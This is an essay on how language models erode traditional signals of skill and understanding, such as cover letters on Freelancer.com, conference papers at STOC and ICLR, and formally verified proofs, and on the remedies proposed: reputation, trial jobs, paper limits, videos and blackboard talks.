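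Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* explains the study clearly but presents the 19% and 14% as changes that took place after language models arrived. Nobody has observed these changes, which are for a hypothetical market where the signal has disappeared completely. Real employers still paid something for tailored applications.

The model's definition of ability also needs care, because a skilled programmer who hates writing proposals would count as less able. The definition has some basis, since freelancers who had spent longer on their applications did finish more jobs with five-star ratings. But the simulation can't show how much worse the finished work would be.

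### Cover letters with and without AI

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website and tool with a simpler measure of tailoring, which counts the words a letter shares with the job post and gives more weight to unusual ones. Their data run from January to September 2023 and include more than 5 million letters for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. Only freelancers on the more expensive membership plans could use the tool, so they could be compared with other freelancers.

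Using the tool raised a letter's tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Freelancers who had previously written generic letters gained the most, which narrowed the gap between strong and weak writers. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers could not tell the two kinds apart. The fall was larger among employers who had recently hired someone for similar work, perhaps because they noticed the change in the letters sooner.

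Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or in wages. This is compatible with the simulated effect on who gets work, because employers can hire different people without changing how many they hire. It fits less well with the simulated 5% fall in wages, but real employers had lost only part of the signal, and the data end five months after the tool's launch.

The two studies seem to conflict on what happens when freelancers spend longer on a draft from the tool. Galdin and Silbert found that the more time a freelancer spent on an application written with the tool, the less tailored it was. Cui and colleagues found that a given freelancer was more likely to get a job when they had edited the draft for longer. Perhaps people cut sentences that repeated the job post and added something the employer cared about more, which neither measure of tailoring would pick up. They may also have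 edited most carefully when a job suited them.

Two field experiments from Tilburg University, reported in *Labor market signals* (2026), also found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weak applicants. But interview invitations did not rise. The improvements were mostly in the standard parts of the letter, which influence recruiters less. On Freelancer.com, by contrast, the tool did well on the part employers had valued, and access to it raised the chance of a callback by about 5%, although that estimate is fragile.

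The studies also differ on how employers treat good letters written by people. In the Tilburg experiments, recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models valued these letters more. On Freelancer.com, the letters lost value along with the rest. Employers can reward human writing only if they can recognise it, and those on Freelancer.com had no information about who had used the tool.

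### What employers used instead

Employers on Freelancer.com relied more on workers' reputations. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the value of reputation rose by about 65%, and Cui and colleagues found that its correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. This was sensible because a record of completed jobs is harder to fake than a letter, and it predicted five-star work both before and after ChatGPT.

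It also makes getting started harder for newcomers, because a careful proposal had been one of their few ways to stand out. People who had never won a job on the site made up 71% of the freelancers who applied before ChatGPT and 84% afterwards. Galdin and Silbert suggest hiring people for short trial jobs, a remedy Stafford likes. A trial costs the employer more than reading a letter, but it tests the work itself and gives a newcomer a first entry in her record.

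Employers also have more applications to read. The average coding job on Freelancer.com attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. In *AI and hiring*, Hempton (2026) says his investment firm used to interview everyone who had a reasonable claim to a job and had personalised their CV to the firm in any way. Most interviews lasted five minutes. The small effort of personalising a CV kept out people who were applying everywhere, and the interviews screened the rest. If AI personalises every CV, a firm with this policy has to interview nearly everyone or find another first filter. The usual alternative is credentials, but Hempton set up his system because he doesn't trust them.

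### Twice as many papers

Employers use cover letters only as evidence about applicants. A proof that correctly answers an important question is valuable whoever found it, but mathematicians also use proofs to judge each other, and AI has made this much harder.

STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, where researchers prove theorems about what computers can do efficiently. Its committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI now makes it much easier for people to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. This matters because people go to STOC to talk as well as to hear results, and an author who doesn't understand a paper can't answer questions about it.

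STOC adopted several rules for its 2027 meeting that it calls experiments. Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. Reviewers can now see authors' names, which were previously hidden from them, and all submissions are public. Each submission must include a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use language models, but authors must disclose any substantial use and are responsible for everything in the paper.

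The previous two STOC meetings had each received about 800 submissions, and the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665. The five-paper limit may still have reduced the total, though nobody knows how many submissions there would have been without it. But it only restrains people who would have sent more than five papers, so it can't prevent an increase caused by hundreds of new authors sending one each.

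Submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, also rose, from 20,000 for 2026 to 60,000 for 2027. ICLR also limits each author to 20 papers, which the blog post *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?*, on Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, considers too lenient compared with STOC's limit. The post also criticises the idea that reviewers can meet their obligation to review by submitting AI-written reports they don't understand. A conference can therefore end up with papers that neither their authors nor their reviewers have understood.

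### What a computer-checked proof settles

Some proofs are so long and specialised that few qualified people are willing to check them, and a referee who can't check every line has to rely partly on the author's reputation. Proof assistants such as Lean can replace this reliance on reputation. A person or an AI writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and the program checks that each step follows from the previous ones by accepted rules.

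In January 2025, Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) predicted that AI would soon make it practical to verify the proofs in ordinary papers by computer. Referees could then concentrate on whether a result deserved publication, and journals might eventually refuse to consider unverified proofs. By February 2026, mathematicians and an AI system called Gauss had formally verified the proofs that won Maryna Viazovska a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). Anybody who can run the verification program can now check that such a proof is correct, which only specialists could judge before.

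But the program checks the formal statement, which may differ from the claim in the paper. Suppose someone sets out to prove that every even number is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" to mean "odd". Lean will accept the proof, because the theorem is now trivial: any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Leo de Moura, who co-founded Lean, told the Stanford symposium that people will still have to check whether the statements and definitions match the paper's intended meaning. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, pointed out that much of mathematics is still missing from the formal libraries. So someone must write new definitions, and an AI may get them wrong.

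If the definitions are right, passing a proof checker is about as strong as evidence of a proof's correctness can be, but it is hardly any evidence that the author understands the proof. Somebody who spent two years on a problem and somebody who pasted it into a chatbot can submit identical files. Hard proofs used to be good evidence of understanding too, because almost nobody could write one without understanding it.

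Mathematicians have reasons besides fair hiring to care about understanding. In 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis was that some problems are so hard that a computer can solve them only by trying nearly every possible answer. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose it about 25 years ago, said in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that he would have preferred the result to come from a person. He said that people who solve a problem also share how they thought about it, which is often worth more than the solution.

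### Talks and interviews as tests of understanding

At the Stanford symposium, the mathematician Terence Tao proposed a different standard for a proof: "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions". STOC's video includes the talk but not the questions, so an author can prepare an explanation with AI and avoid whatever she doesn't understand. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* forbid AI-generated presentations but allow AI to help prepare the slides and organise the talk. Only one author has to present, so the video of a paper with four authors may not show whether the other three understand it.

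Under Spence's theory, the video is informative only if it is much harder to make without understanding the paper. An author who knows the work well might need two hours to plan and record it, and one who doesn't might need a day to rehearse an AI-written script. The extra time could deter people who submit papers casually, but a day is little work for a publication at a leading conference. The video may therefore do more to limit the number of papers than to show who understands them.

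Reviewers don't have to watch the videos. At 25 minutes each, the videos for all 1,665 submissions would take nearly 700 hours to watch once, or about 7 hours for each of the committee's 99 members. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its mathematics. STOC tells authors that it won't judge production quality, but a nervous speaker, or one working in a second language, may still seem to understand less than she does. Ware and Williams found that delivery could hide differences in content from students. STOC's reviewers know far more than those students, which should help, but delivery may still mislead them.

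In a live interview, the interviewer can ask about a case the candidate has not prepared. For example, the standard proof that √2 is not a fraction supposes that √2 = p/q in lowest terms, so that p² = 2q². Then p² is even, so p must be even, and it follows that q is even too, which contradicts p/q being in lowest terms. Anyone can memorise this. To test whether a candidate understands what the proof depends on, an interviewer could ask why the same argument doesn't show that √4 is not a fraction, since √4 is 2. The argument fails for √4 because 4 can divide p² without dividing p, as when p is 6, whereas if 2 divides p², it must divide p.

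An interviewer has to know the subject well to ask such questions about a research paper, and a department hiring its first specialist in some area may have nobody who does. Interviews are also a better test of whether candidates can explain the work than of whether they can do it. Wouter Durville, whose company sells skills tests, argues in TechRadar's *Why your best-interviewing AI candidate may not be your best AI hire* that employers filling AI jobs should test practical skills. His company would benefit if they did, but his concern fits the case of Collins, who answered physicists' questions convincingly but could not do a calculation.

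A talk can also show that the speaker understands a proof they had no part in finding. OpenAI's AI-generated results in October 2026 included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist in Texas, studied the proof with several colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, then gave two whiteboard talks on it. Aaronson writes in *Podcast about the Topic* that she probably now understands it as well as anyone. If she had been a job candidate with her name on the proof, the talks would have been excellent evidence that she understood it but no evidence that she had discovered it.

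### Three papers and a chalk talk

Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes and recommends a proposal by a group of theory faculty to change how hiring committees assess candidates. Committees would consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three from then onwards, which the candidate would choose. They would also test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands these works, for example with a blackboard talk or longer technical interviews.

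Limits on how many papers applicants can submit are already common in Europe. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts reports that every hiring committee she has served on asked for three papers, and that German and Dutch research funders also judge applicants on a small selection. She argues that a fourth paper is then worth writing only if it is better than one of the first three, so nobody gains by publishing a weekend project written with ChatGPT.

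That argument works if the committee can tell such a project from careful work. If a candidate uses AI to produce 60 papers and 5% of them are excellent, she will have three excellent papers to submit, and a committee that judges only the papers may prefer her to someone who wrote three good ones by hand. Choosing the best three of many still rewards volume, much as private testing in an arena rewards a developer who submits many variants. The limit on papers therefore depends on the second half of the proposal, in which the committee questions the candidate about them. A more certain benefit of the limit is that three papers are few enough to read. When Fortnow chaired a department, he asked candidates for a single paper, and he isn't sure that his colleagues always read even that.

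Fortnow doubts that the other usual signals will help much. Candidates may disclose how they used AI, but once committees judge these disclosures, candidates will word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. Recommendation letters in computer science are as positive as the writer can make them without lying, so experienced readers discount the praise. Many letters now seem to be written by AI, which makes it harder to tell how much to discount. Fortnow suggests that an AI interviewer could check how well candidates understand their research, though he suspects departments would be uneasy about it.

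The proposal's cut-off date will also favour established researchers. They can still present everything they published before July 2026, when a paper was better evidence that its author understood it. Like the freelancers with long records, they have a history that newcomers can't produce. A student who starts research now will have only three papers and her performance at the blackboard to show.
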